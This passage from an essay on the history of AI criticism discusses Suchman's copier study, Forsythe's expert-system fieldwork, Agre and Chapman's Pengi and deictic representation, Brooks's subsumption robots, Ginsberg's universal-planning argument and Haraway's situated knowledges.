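Shutting the wrong cover is an ordinary mistake, and anybody standing nearby would have pointed to the right one. The sensors registered only that the unit was closed, and the program then did what its designers intended. Suchman was more interested in the pair's next inference, when they took an old instruction for a new one. If a person gives you an instruction, watches you act and then gives you another, you assume that you did the first thing properly. If she repeats herself, you assume that she wants it done again or that you got it wrong. A human instructor does not silently return to an earlier instruction because you have undone its result, and the users had no reason to expect the copier to do so.

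Other pairs got into the same loop and explained it differently. One woman decided that the copier would continue by itself, and waited. When nothing happened, she reread the instructions and noticed a remark that opening the unit allowed the user to place the document. She concluded that her page was in the wrong position, though the copier could not detect how a page was positioned.

In another recording, the user's mistake went unnoticed. She wanted four copies of a document several pages long. She put the first page in the automatic feeder, received four copies of it, and asked aloud whether the machine had made four of the first. A bystander would have realised from the question that she did not know the feeder took all the pages at once. The screen showed only that the copies had been made, which she could take as a yes. She removed the first page and put in the second. The program,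 still finishing the first job, registered paper in the feeder and kept displaying the instruction to remove the original. She thought she had already removed it, and nothing further happened.

Some users learned what the sensors registered and tried to exploit it. One pair had finished making loose copies of their bound pages, but the program kept returning them to the instructions for bound documents. They opened and shut the unit so that it would "think we're done". Suchman notes that this failed only because they moved the wrong part, and that opening and closing the smaller cover would have worked.

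An engineer could reply that these are faults in one copier. A clearer name for the cover would have prevented the loop, and a question about the number of pages might have caught the mistake with the feeder. Suchman grants that a designer could easily think of such a test for the feeder, but expects other misunderstandings to be harder to test for. Her recordings don't show how much harder, because she chose tasks known to give beginners trouble and did not count how often each kind of trouble occurred. She also had no rival design to compare, so her study shows in detail how misunderstandings arise, but not whether a system built on another theory would have produced fewer of them.

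Better sensors might not have been enough, though. Suchman cites a 1982 study by Julie Burke, in which instructors helped apprentices assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, the instructors gave short descriptions and watched to see whether more was needed. On the telephone they could not see the apprentice, but they listened for him or her to confirm or repeat each instruction and adjusted what they said. Instructors who recorded their advice on tape gave overlong descriptions, apparently to guard against every possible confusion. Being able to respond to each other mattered more than whether the two people spoke or wrote. The copier's users could not even tell it that they had already done something.

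Ordinary usability testing would probably have exposed the badly named cover, but it might not have revealed that users interpret a machine's silences and repetitions as they would a person's. Suchman reached this finding through conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies how people take turns and repair misunderstandings when they talk. An engineer can use the finding without accepting the rest of her theory, for instance by making the screen show clearly when the program has gone back a step.

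### What Suchman claimed about plans

Suchman argues that a plan neither determines what a person does nor adequately describes it afterwards. A plan has to be vague, because nobody knows exactly what the circumstances will be. An account given afterwards leaves out the improvising. She uses the term "situated action" to stress that what people do depends essentially on their circumstances, and she treats plans as one of the resources they use in those circumstances.

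In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will see it, but she still has to work out which hill is the one on the map. Similarly, a shopping list records the intended result of a trip, but the shopper still has to find the aisles and choose between brands. AI researchers would not explain how anyone shops by writing a more detailed list.

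She accepts that people sometimes plan. On her account, they stop to deliberate and formulate rules at a breakdown, an idea that she, like Winograd and Flores, took from Heidegger. But some of her sentences can be read as saying that people never plan. In one she writes that rationality anticipates and reconstructs action "rather than" directing it. This is true if directing an action means settling every movement, but few planning researchers would have denied it. By 1972 the robot Shakey, at the Stanford Research Institute, had a program that monitored its plans as it carried them out and could trigger a new one. If directing only means influencing what someone does, her sentence is false, since the shopper buys bacon partly because it is on her list.

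Her better point is about how the help system interpreted its users. The system checked the state of the copier after every step, so it was not following its plan blindly. It went wrong because its designers assumed that a user who was following the instructions had the plan behind them in mind, when the user was trying to find out what the plan was.

### Two ways of crossing the sea

The preface opens with a passage in which Gerald Berreman, Suchman's thesis adviser, summarises a 1964 article by Thomas Gladwin. In this account, a European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage trying to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves, stars and the sound of water against the hull. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman writes that these navigators represent the two views of action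 that her thesis compares.

In the body of the thesis, she introduces "situated action" as her name for an approach suggested by ethnomethodology. This branch of sociology, founded by Harold Garfinkel, studies how people make sense of each other's actions in everyday life. She also draws on the philosopher George Herbert Mead. Her own evidence comes from the copier, and the navigators are an opening image rather than the source of the idea.

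Suchman's image of the Trukese navigator also needs correcting. In 1983 Edwin Hutchins, who studies cognition and navigation, described how navigators in the Caroline Islands, which include Truk, memorise the stars that mark the way to each island. They divide a voyage into stages by imagining another island sliding backwards beneath the stars. This method is much like a plan, though nobody draws it on a chart. The correction doesn't undermine Suchman's argument, because she did not mean that only Micronesians improvise. She writes that action is essentially "Trukese" whether or not someone has planned it, so European navigators must also respond to conditions as they arise.

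### The exchange with Vera and Simon

In 1993 the journal *Cognitive Science* published a debate about situated action. It began with an article by Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, "Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation". They grouped Suchman with several engineers, including Agre and Chapman, whose program Pengi played a video game without building conventional plans. Vera and Simon interpreted the whole group as claiming that symbolic models cannot explain how people deal with the real world, and that planning and internal representation are irrelevant to everyday activity.

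Vera and Simon's argument depends on a broad definition of a symbol as a pattern that stands for something. The pattern doesn't have to be a word, or conscious, or part of a complete description of the world. Suppose that the guest in the strange kitchen sees a cupboard above the kettle and opens it. On their view, a symbol in her head must register the cupboard as a likely place for coffee, and something must connect this with the act of opening it. An "if this, then that" rule can make the connection. By this definition, an agent that reacts to its surroundings is also a symbol system, even if its builders say that it isn't. Vera and Simon added that symbolic programs already coped with fast-changing surroundings, and that the supposed alternatives were themselves full of symbols.

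Suchman replied in the same issue. She objected to being grouped with people who held different views, and denied ever arguing against plans or symbols as such. She wanted to know how people use the plans, instructions and maps they make. She argued that planning is itself something people do in particular circumstances, so a theory that starts with the plan already in someone's head leaves out part of what it should explain.

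Vera and Simon could write a rule for the two women in the recording of the wrong cover: if a display changes after you act, conclude that your action was correct. A program with this rule would make the same mistake. To that extent, situated action can be described in symbols, and nothing in Suchman's recordings contradicts this. But somebody has to discover the rule first, and Suchman found it by examining how people respond to each other in conversation. She does not explain what happens in a person's brain between the display changing and the wrong conclusion.

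Most of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Simon thought explaining behaviour meant specifying a mechanism that would produce it, preferably as a running program, while Suchman thought it meant showing how people use whatever is at hand to make their actions intelligible to themselves and others. Vera and Simon also define a symbol as any internal pattern that stands for something, which makes their main thesis very hard to refute, because almost any machine that responds sensibly to its surroundings will contain symbols.

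Neither side settled the underlying factual question of whether engineers could write enough rules to handle the repeats, silences and odd questions of ordinary users, or whether exceptions would keep coming. Vera and Simon's successful programs are evidence that engineers could write enough rules for the tasks those programs covered. The copier is evidence that exceptions would keep coming, but it was only one machine with few sensors.

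### Inside the expert-system laboratories

Suchman studied people using a system, whereas the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the people who built them. From 1986 she worked for years as an observer in American laboratories that made expert systems. An expert system contains a specialist's knowledge, usually as a large set of if-then rules, and applies it to new cases. Knowledge engineers produce the rules, often by interviewing the specialist. Sengers warns that cultural critics may misunderstand the practices they criticise because they tend not to take part in them, but Forsythe's long fieldwork makes this charge difficult to bring against her.

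In "Engineering Knowledge" (1993) she reported that the engineers spoke of acquiring or extracting knowledge, as though it were a substance that the expert had and the machine needed. They assumed that it was conscious and explicit, and that it stayed the same when moved from one setting to another. An anthropologist would expect much of what a doctor knows to be tacit, and some of it to be specific to a particular clinic. The engineers mostly relied on what experts told them in interviews and seldom watched them at work. When an expert's account was muddled or incomplete, they tended to blame the expert.

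Forsythe found a similar pattern when she asked the engineers about their own jobs. They said their work was solving problems and building systems. She saw them spend a large part of the day in meetings, answering messages, teaching, raising money and looking after the computers, but they counted hardly any of this as work. She called the omission "the deletion of the social", adapting an idea from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. Forsythe argued that people who leave colleagues and conversations out of descriptions of their own work will also leave them out when they describe a doctor's, so the finished system represents the doctor as reasoning alone.

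In the engineers' partial defence, a rule-based program can use only what somebody has stated, so they had a practical reason to concentrate on expertise that could be stated. Forsythe's criticism is strongest where they forgot they had made this selection and treated the rules as the whole of the expertise. They were then surprised when a system that did well on standard cases failed on slightly unusual ones. Her fieldwork makes the link between narrow interviews and brittle systems plausible, but she did not test it. A test would require two teams to build the same system, one from interviews and the other from long observation.

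### The migraine project

In the early 1990s a team at the University of Pittsburgh set out to build a system that would explain migraine to patients. This time anthropologists, including Forsythe, were on the team from the start. They observed consultations between neurologists and patients and interviewed both groups.

The fieldworkers found that patients often left without the explanation they wanted. Many feared that their headaches meant something worse, such as a brain tumour, but did not tell the doctor. They also wanted to know how to keep a job or look after children while in pain, and what to tell people who thought they were exaggerating. Neurologists talked mainly about symptoms, diagnosis and drugs.

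Bruce Buchanan, Johanna Moore, Forsythe and colleagues described the prototype in 1995. A patient answered questions about her headaches on a computer and then received an explanation written for her case, in which she could select parts of the text to ask for more. The team used some of the field observations to decide what patients might want explained, including questions that they tended not to raise with a doctor. For example, a programmer who had talked only to neurologists could easily have missed patients' unspoken fear of a tumour.

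But in "New Bottles, Old Wine" (1996) Forsythe judged that the system still mostly presented the doctors' view of migraine. It took the diagnosis as given and offered medical information about it. It included little of what patients had learned from living with the condition, though other patients might have found this useful. She concluded that a system meant to give patients more power could end up strengthening the doctor's position.

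In her account, this happened without anyone rejecting the fieldwork. The team had defined the problem from the start as a lack of information, which a computer is a natural way to remedy. If they had defined it as doctors not listening, the remedy might have been a different kind of appointment. The division of labour also mattered, because anthropologists supplied observations but other people decided what to turn into code. A patient's account of losing her friends' sympathy is harder to fit into a database than a drug's side effects. The designers also all assumed that real knowledge about migraine is medical knowledge, so they had no reason to notice the assumption.

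Forsythe was assessing a project she had worked on, and she based her argument more on the system's design than on what happened to patients who used it. Some patients may have wanted what it provided, since a frightened person can be glad to read a neurologist's explanation in plain words even if it leaves out her own experience. The project is still unusually good evidence of how anthropologists influenced a system, because the fieldwork and the software can be compared. The anthropologists changed the contents of the explanations much more than they changed the team's idea of what an explanation was.

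### Who repairs the machine's mistakes?

The sociologist Harry Collins helped to build an expert system for growing crystals. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he argued that such systems work as well as they do because their users repair their mistakes, usually without noticing. On a cheap calculator that keeps seven decimal places, 7 divided by 11 and multiplied by 11 comes to 6.9999996. The user reads this as 7 and says that the calculator can do arithmetic. In the same way, someone who consults an expert system uses their own judgement to tell which questions apply and which advice to ignore. Suchman describes an experiment by Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found consistent advice in the answers, and when two answers conflicted, some supposed that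 the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind. Suchman thought that this tendency to find sense in answers helped explain the success of Weizenbaum's ELIZA. Collins concluded that a demonstration by skilled users can make a system look more expert than it is, because they correct its mistakes. A crystal grower may get good results from a program that would be useless to a beginner, who does not know which mistakes to correct.

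## Agre and Chapman build on the critique, 1985–1997

In the early 1980s Philip Agre, a doctoral student at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, watched himself wash the dishes, whereas Suchman and Forsythe watched other people at work. He arrived at MIT knowing little besides mathematics and computing, took a year off to read, and then spent a long time looking for an original thesis topic. Agre (1997) recalls in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* that every topic he tried led him to a few technical solutions that other people had already found.

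### Notes from the kitchen sink

Agre had become preoccupied with planning, so he began to write down examples from his own life in as much detail as he could remember. He made up names for anything that seemed relevant to a technical question. A "hassle", for instance, was a small, recurring problem in a routine, such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit. After writing out one hassle, he noticed similar ones elsewhere, and noticing them changed his routines. He and his fellow student David Chapman called the method "intermediation" because it worked best with names at a middle level of abstraction.

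Psychologists had long ago given up introspection as a research method. Agre replied that AI researchers use it for inspiration, and that he was recording episodes of activity, whereas the psychologists had tried to observe mental processes. His notebooks are a reasonable source of ideas for a program, but they are weak evidence about how people in general behave, because they describe one man's kitchen in terms he chose himself.

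They persuaded Agre that AI had the wrong picture of ordinary life. Agre (1997), in *Computation and Human Experience*, contrasts the two pictures point by point:

| Question | Planning view | Agre's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Why is activity orderly? | People make plans and carry them out | Order emerges as people deal with familiar surroundings |
| How do people act? | They follow plans, and surprises are marginal | They improvise, continually deciding again what to do |
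| What is the world like? | Hostile, a series of problems to anticipate | Benign, so people can ignore a possible difficulty until they have some reason to worry about it |

Improvisation and routine are compatible on this view. Someone who decides afresh every morning how to make coffee will do much the same thing each time, because the kettle and the cups are where they were yesterday. The claim that the world is benign is more doubtful. It suits a kitchen, but a pilot has good reason to think about trouble before any sign of it appears.

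### Reading Heidegger as an engineer

Agre could explain these ideas only to a few friends, so he went to people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI. Dreyfus and Suchman started him on Heidegger's *Being and Time* and Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. He found both books impenetrable, partly because he read everything as a specification for a mechanism. To an engineer reading that way, Heidegger's remark about the carpenter and the hammer sounds like a proposal to give the carpenter no mental representation of the hammer. Agre made progress when he began to read the books as descriptions of what ordinary activity is like.

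In *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, Michel Foucault suggested that when two schools are fighting, one can ask whether both belong to a single way of thinking and how it arose. Agre applied this to behaviourism, which explained behaviour as responses to stimuli, and to the cognitive psychology that displaced it. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram denied that isolated responses could explain how people organise what they do, but went to the opposite extreme and attributed all the organisation to mental structures called Plans. Agre's alternative belongs to neither school, since he looked for the source of order in the interaction between people and their surroundings.

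Agre says the notebooks came first and the books then gave him words for intuitions he already had. In his thesis acknowledgements, he thanks Suchman for introducing him to the intellectual cultures "within which I first believed what I heard myself saying". So the humanities may have given him the confidence to pursue the idea more than the idea itself.

### RA and the running argument

In his thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) turned improvisation into a procedure he called a running argument. At every moment, the program works out again what to do by weighing the considerations for and against each available action. If it were controlling the guest in the strange kitchen, it would have a reason to fetch the cafetière until she found the instant coffee. At the next moment that reason would no longer hold, and the program would have no old plan to repair.

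A program that reasoned from scratch every time would be far too slow. Agre used dependency maintenance, in which the program records the premises that led to each conclusion. When the same premises hold again, it can reinstate the conclusion without repeating the reasoning, so only new situations take much work. The scheme depends on the repetitive world described in his table, and Agre accepted that it would fail in a chaotic one.

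Agre's program RA used running arguments to move blocks around a simulated table, much like the one in Winograd's SHRDLU. He traced the program's difficulties to the connection between its symbols and the blocks. Each block had a name, such as A or B, and the program could always identify each block by its name. People washing cups don't have a name for each one. Names also limit what a program can reuse, since a record about block A will not match when the same trouble arises with block C.

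### How Pengi plays

Chapman wrote the next program, Pengi, when Agre was despairing of his own attempts to implement his newer ideas. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) presented the program as evidence that very simple machinery could produce activity that looks planned. The program played the video game Pengo, whose rules Spector quotes in *Situated Activity*. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while being chased by bees, which kill the penguin if they get close enough. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and the player attacks the bees by sliding blocks into them.

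One of Pengi's two main parts is a visual system based on a theory that the vision scientist Shimon Ullman proposed in 1984. Ullman suggested that people answer questions about a scene by stringing together a few basic operations, such as shifting attention to a spot or marking a place to return to. He called these sequences visual routines. Pengi's visual system has a few markers, which point to places in the image, and operations for moving them.

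The other part is a central system made of logic gates, the simple components that combine on/off signals in any computer. It contains no map of the maze and no plan. Roughly, the program repeats this cycle:

1. The visual system reports on the marked places, for example that one marker is on a bee.
2. The reports pass through the gates. Some combinations of signals propose a move, and others overrule it.
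3. The resulting signals move the penguin and also tell the visual system where to shift its markers.

People often call Pengi "reactive", meaning that it responds only to what its sensors register at that moment. Chapman (1989) rejected the label in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. The markers stay where the program last put them, so they act as a small memory and allow Pengi to respond differently to identical images.

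### One bee, described twice

The markers allowed Agre and Chapman to do without names like A and B. Linguists use "deictic" for words such as "this", "here" and "you", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. In Agre's deictic representation, a program identifies things by their relation to the agent and their role in its activity. An objective representation identifies things independently of the agent's position and purposes.

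Suppose that the penguin is standing immediately to the left of an ice block. To the right of the block are two empty squares and then a bee. In objective terms, the program's records might include the following:

- The penguin is at (3, 4).
- Block 12 is at (4, 4).
- Squares (5, 4) and (6, 4) are empty.
- Bee 7 is at (7, 4).

The program would also need a general rule that the penguin should kick any block it is next to if a bee is in line beyond the block and the squares between the block and the bee are empty. To apply this rule, the program has to keep the position of every object up to date and search for a block and a bee that satisfy it. With 60 blocks and 5 bees, there are 300 possible pairs. A sensible programmer would check only the blocks next to the penguin, but that already means sorting objects by their relation to the agent.

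In deictic terms, the program needs only "the block beside me" and "the bee I am after". It could put one marker on the nearest bee and another on the block between the penguin and that bee. A third marker starts at the block and jumps to the right across free space until it reaches something. If it lands on the bee's marker, the way is clear, and a gate triggers a kick. The program never records which block or which bee these are, or where the other 59 blocks are.

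If the bee flies off and another approaches, the first marker moves to the new bee, and the same gates do the same job. If the program used names, it would have to start a record for bee 9 and fit the general rule to it. Heidegger's carpenter similarly deals with the hammer as the thing to drive the nail with, and any decent hammer will do.

Sometimes an object's identity matters, though. If the player won a bonus for killing one particular bee, and that bee looked like the others, Pengi would lose track of it as soon as the marker moved elsewhere. Agre allowed that an agent might also use objective representations, but he thought they almost always got in the way. In 1991 the computer scientists Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard found another problem when they combined deictic representation with learning by trial and error. Deictic representation keeps circuitry like Pengi's simple by leaving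 out most of the scene, so two situations that call for different actions can look the same through the markers. A program that can't tell them apart will learn from success in one to take the same action in the other, where it is wrong.

### Robots without German philosophy

Rodney Brooks, who worked in the same laboratory, also did without a planner. A typical robot of the time built a model of its surroundings from its sensors, used the model to make a plan, and then moved. In a 1986 paper Brooks divided the control system into layers by activity rather than into these stages. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors through simple circuits, and each could work without the layers above it.

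Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture because a higher layer takes control by replacing some of the signals in a lower one. When the third layer picks a destination, its heading replaces the random one from the wandering layer. The lowest layer still turns the robot away from any obstacle. If the third layer breaks down, the robot goes back to wandering without running into walls.

Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built a robot called Herbert that collected drink cans from offices. One part drove it towards tables and another turned it to face a can. The arm reached out once the wheels had stopped, without a message from any other part that a can was there. Brooks recommended using the world as its own model. A robot that keeps no record of cans doesn't need to update one when somebody moves a can.

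In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks wrote that his approach had some similarities to work inspired by Heidegger, such as Agre and Chapman's, but that his own "was not so inspired" and rested purely on engineering considerations. People can misjudge what has influenced them, but the dates support his account. In 2007 Dreyfus recalled that Agre and another student, John Batali, had invited him to speak at the laboratory in March 1986, and that Minsky had shouted at one of the students for it. Brooks had already circulated his architecture as a laboratory memo in September 1985.

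Others gave practical reasons too. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, argued that a robot in an unpredictable environment must respond to changes and check that its actions are having the intended effects. A builder can accept this argument without any philosophy. Chapman, who created Pengi with Agre, wrote that several researchers, including himself, had independently concluded in 1985 that activity did not require plans. He also had a technical reason to abandon the planner, having argued on mathematical grounds that classical planning took too much computation to be feasible.

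So engineers did not need the humanities to drop the planner. They might have needed them for deictic representation, which none of Brooks's robots required and which closely matches what Heidegger wrote about tools. Even that is uncertain, because Chapman defended Pengi's sparing use of representation with vision research suggesting that people can keep track of only a handful of items at once. Someone who had read Ullman but not Heidegger might have arrived at markers, but it is less clear that they would have gone on to deny that an agent needs to know which object is which.

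It is also awkward for the humanist account that Agre and Chapman, who had read the philosophers of embodiment, wrote a program that controlled a cartoon penguin in a video game, while Brooks, who said Heidegger had not inspired him, built robots that moved through real offices.

### Could a penguin make cake?

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg of Stanford attacked systems that relied on universal plans, and he included Pengi among them. Marcel Schoppers had introduced the term "universal plan" for a complete table of responses. Ginsberg defined it as a function that assigns to every possible situation an action the agent can perform immediately. He argued that the table would almost always be too big.

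His argument starts with an agent that has *n* on/off sensors. If every combination of readings is possible, there are 2<sup>n</sup> situations. If the agent has *a* basic actions and may perform any set of them together, it has 2<sup>a</sup> choices in each situation. The number of different universal plans is therefore

$$\left(2^{a}\right)^{2^{n}}$$

Ginsberg then counted the circuits that someone could build from *g* gates with two inputs each. There are 16 kinds of such gate. Each of the 2*g* gate inputs and *a* outputs can take its signal from any gate or sensor, which gives *g* + *n* possibilities. So there are at most

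$$16^{g}\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

circuits. Every plan needs a different circuit, so the second number must be at least as large as the first. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

$$4g + (2g+a)\log_2(g+n) \ge a\,2^{n}$$

The right-hand side doubles with each extra sensor, and *g* has to grow almost as fast. For a single yes-or-no action, the formula requires about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 20 million with 30.

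Ginsberg's example was nine lettered blocks to be stacked so that they spell "fruitcake". There are more than 362,880 possible arrangements, and a universal plan must specify what to do in each. He described Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes gives a bad answer. He thought this was acceptable for a video game but not for tasks that require thought.

Chapman replied in the same issue that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary functions, most of which have no pattern. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels would also need an impossibly large circuit. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. Schoppers defended universal plans largely on this ground too. Chapman also argued that Pengi's markers give it a memory, whereas Ginsberg's universal plan depends only on current sensor readings.

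He backed this up with Blockhead, a program that he had written in a day. It copied any stack of lettered blocks, using five markers and a central circuit of 152 gates. The procedure went as follows:

1. Find the bottom block of the stack to be copied, and mark it.
2. Find another block with the same letter, and mark that.
3. If anything is on top of the second block, move it to the table, one block at a time.
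4. Put the second block on the growing copy.
5. Move the first marker up one block. If there is nothing there, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Chapman ran Blockhead on 45 blocks, which have about 10<sup>56</sup> arrangements. Blockhead never distinguished between most of them, because it cleared a block without identifying which blocks were on top of it. This is a convincing answer to the counting argument. Ginsberg had partly anticipated it, since he admitted that his argument might seem to rule out planning programs as well, and that he was relying on the world being predictable.

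But Chapman worked out the stacking procedure himself and then wired it into Blockhead. The program shows that an agent can carry out such a procedure without a plan, but not how an agent could find the procedure on its own. Chapman also acknowledged that Blockhead's visual system read the simulation's data directly, so the program did not have to recognise a block in an image.

Ginsberg's story about a baby is harder to answer. Someone is trying to put two blocks together while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a few rounds, the person may carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. A program like Pengi would lock the baby away only if its designer had anticipated that option. Chapman conceded that Pengi could not recognise some kinds of new situation, was suited only to its own game, and could not improve with practice. He attributed these faults to Pengi, not to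 the research programme, and expected work on learning to address all of them.

Chapman also accepted that many tasks require plans, and he wanted researchers to study how people use them, as Suchman had. Chapman (1990) completed his thesis the following year. Its program, Sonja, played a video game while taking instructions from a person. He dismissed the more obvious solution, attaching a conventional planner to a reactive system, as combining the worst of both. He was wrong about this. Roboticists built many such hybrids in the 1990s, and in May 1999 NASA's Remote Agent, which joined a planner to a system that carried out its plans flexibly, controlled a spacecraft.

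### Earwigs and relevance

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, made a broader objection in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He agreed that a creature could do a surprising amount without concepts if its senses were tuned to the right features of its surroundings. Brooks hoped to progress from insect-like robots to something like human intelligence. Kirsh doubted that adding more layers of the same kind would be enough, because some tasks require an agent to respond to things that are not in front of it. These include taking precautions against a distant danger, following a new recipe, and predicting what another person will do.

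The guest in the kitchen leaves the last of the milk for her hosts, who are still asleep. To do this, she has to think about people who are absent and how disappointed they would be at breakfast if the milk were gone, which no sensor can register because it has not happened. It is hard to see how a marker on the milk could do this thinking for her.

Chapman and Agre had the outline of an answer to Kirsh's objection. In a paper from the 1980s, now on Chapman's website Meaningness, they argued that abstract reasoning emerges from concrete activity, much as some developmental psychologists think each stage of childhood builds on the one before. They asked how machinery for simple action could give rise to abstract thought, but Pengi does not demonstrate this. Kirsh's objection therefore holds against the programs, though it does not rule out someone eventually building the missing stages.

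In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007), Dreyfus praised Brooks for getting rid of internal models and Agre for trying to program Heidegger's account of tools. But he judged that both had avoided the problem of relevance, because their systems could not learn that something new had become important. Brooks's robots responded to a few fixed features that their builders had chosen. Agre had built the relevance of each object into Pengi, which kicked a block when the block was in the right place.

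This verdict is fair as a description of the machines. Pengi can safely ignore the other 59 blocks only because Chapman knew in advance that they would not matter, and Chapman had conceded much the same in 1989. The verdict is less fair as a test of Agre's aims, because he had offered a model of certain aspects of routine activity, in which the same things tend to matter from day to day.

Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, goes further than Dreyfus, who allowed that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Masís argues that nobody could program what Heidegger meant. On his reading, Heidegger described human existence as open, and any mechanism turns that openness into one more fact about a thing. If Masís is right, no improvement to Pengi would capture what Heidegger meant. But it's unclear what a brain has that a mechanism must lack, and Masís would have to explain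 this before engineers had reason to give up.

### What Agre thought had gone wrong

In his 1997 chapter, Agre criticized the viewpoint he had given his own programs. RA and Pengi both saw their worlds from directly above, as if from infinitely far away. Many diagrams in AI papers used this viewpoint, which made it seem natural for an agent to have the whole scene in front of it. Agre had set out to replace the picture of a mind surveying a model of the world, but he had reproduced part of that picture in the layout of the screen.

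Pengi also had no body, so it was not strongly tied to one place. A person at a sink can ignore the hallway behind her. For Pengi, any part of the screen might matter at any moment, and it constantly moved its few markers to the most urgent objects. It could follow a particular bee only by tracking it across the screen. Agre compared this tracking to RA's reliance on names.

The choice of game made this worse, because Agre's theory was about routine life in a benign world, and he and Chapman had tested it in a partly random world full of bees trying to kill the player. Pengi could not depend on things staying where it had left them, as people can in their own kitchens. Agre later returned to benign environments in his work with Ian Horswill. In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), they argued that researchers should include an agent's customs and conventions in their description of its environment,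 and showed how these reduce the computation it needs. For example, a cook who always puts used utensils in the sink doesn't have to remember which ones are dirty. Their work treats culture as something an engineer can analyse, which Agre could not do with Pengi's maze.

Agre was also suspicious of Pengi's success. He attributed the 1987 paper's many citations partly to the US military's new interest in autonomous battlefield robots. Military funders and AI researchers soon agreed on the importance of "reactive planning" in uncertain environments, mostly without consulting him or Chapman. The Pentagon's research agency was supporting the laboratory at the time. Agre wondered whether the same shift had influenced the laboratory's tolerance of their odd project, or even the project itself, but said he could not know. These doubts about the project's origins and reception do not count against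 deictic representation as an idea.

The phrase "reactive planning" illustrates another of his complaints. In AI, a plan is technically a structure of symbols that a machine executes much like a program, but when applied to people the word can mean anything orderly that they do. Miller, Galanter and Pribram had defined a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that controls the order of its operations. So if someone denies that people execute program-like structures, an AI researcher hears a denial that their behaviour has any coherent cause, and if someone builds a program without a planner, the researcher can always find a plan in it. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989), for instance, sorted the whole field into two kinds of reactive plan, while noting that Chapman would object to the word. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) likewise interpreted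 the new programs as symbolic.

Agre did not think his opponents were dishonest, and he granted that they were partly right, because his programs were technically incremental advances. He still thought it unfair that they habitually demanded a better program before they would listen, since critics then had to express their disagreement in the language they disagreed with. But a researcher who has often heard people exaggerate what modest programs achieve has some reason to make that demand.

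### Critical technical practice

Agre listed four obstacles to building an alternative:

1. It is hard to become aware of everything that the existing methods assume.
2. Someone with a different intuition still has to turn it into a new technical method.
3. Colleagues will tend to interpret the new method as an old one.
4. Any real application requires several methods at once, and the ones borrowed from existing practice can pull the new one back towards the old way of working.

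Pengi ran into several difficulties. Agre took years to turn his intuitions into a program, and he needed Chapman to write it. They used a video game as the test, so Pengi took on the game's hostile world and its overhead view, which they did not notice until later. Ginsberg classified Pengi as an approximate plan.

Agre responded by proposing what he called a critical technical practice, which makes reflecting on technical work part of doing it. In *Computation and Human Experience*, he says that philosophers had already argued at length against the isolated mind, and that he wanted to make the argument "technologically". He wanted engineers' own failures, rather than Heidegger's authority, to give them a reason to take such criticism seriously.

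One technique is to reverse a field's central metaphor. The critic identifies the metaphor that organises the work, asks what the field treats as marginal, and tries to build a system around that instead. Planning research centred on a plan in the head and left improvisation at the margin, so Agre started with improvisation and treated plans as an occasional aid. The builder then has to examine how the new system fails, because the new metaphor will also marginalise something.

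The other technique is to treat a technical impasse as a possible symptom of a philosophical mistake. Agre recommended that critics first work out what trouble a mistaken idea should cause in practice, and then look for it. His own best example is RA. He suspected that AI researchers confused representations with the things they represent. When RA had difficulty with its blocks, he traced the trouble to the names that tied each symbol to its object, and this diagnosis led to deictic representation.

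This technique could make a critic's diagnosis impossible to refute. The critic can count any predicted trouble that appears as confirmation, and when none appears, Agre suggested asking whether vague language or a convenient experiment has hidden it. He did accept that some difficulties are superficial and will pass. A critic could reduce the danger by saying beforehand what would count against the diagnosis. For example, Agre blamed Pengi's frantic attention partly on its lack of a body. One could test this by giving the program a penguin's-eye view of the same maze and seeing whether it coped better with less information.

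When Agre first tried to reform AI, he thought he could discard the idea of a mind set apart from the world, along with everything that rested on it, and start again. By 1997 he no longer thought anyone could do this. His training had given him habits of thought, ways of framing questions and standard techniques that were more deeply ingrained than he realized, and he compared giving them up to deciding to stop being American and start being Thai. He and Chapman had not noticed the assumption of an overhead view in Pengi, even though they were looking for exactly that kind of assumption.

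Agre now hoped for a cycle in which each impasse leads to criticism, a new design and a more instructive impasse. This cycle requires critics to judge a project by how well its researchers grapple with its difficulties, even if the critics think its assumptions are wrong, and to keep talking to the people who hold those assumptions. Agre found this the hardest part. By then he had left AI for the social sciences, and he wrote that he would probably no longer pursue this approach himself. Interface designers and others later took it up.

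## Feminist and cultural critics ask whose reason is modelled

Agre blamed his technical training for Pengi's overhead view of its maze. The historian of science Donna Haraway had criticised a similar viewpoint in science as a whole in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), calling it the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular. She argued that eyes, cameras and satellites all see from some position and with some equipment, and that scientists do too. She used "situated knowledge" to mean knowledge that comes with an admission of where the knower stands, so that others can hold the knower to account.

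Haraway rejected relativism, the idea that every view is as good as any other, as another way of speaking from no particular position. She also warned that people with little power do not automatically see better. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Gender-Free?*, Vendramin adopts her point that knowledge can be impersonal and still depend on an observer. For instance, a table of average heights names no individuals, but it depends on someone's choice of whom to measure.

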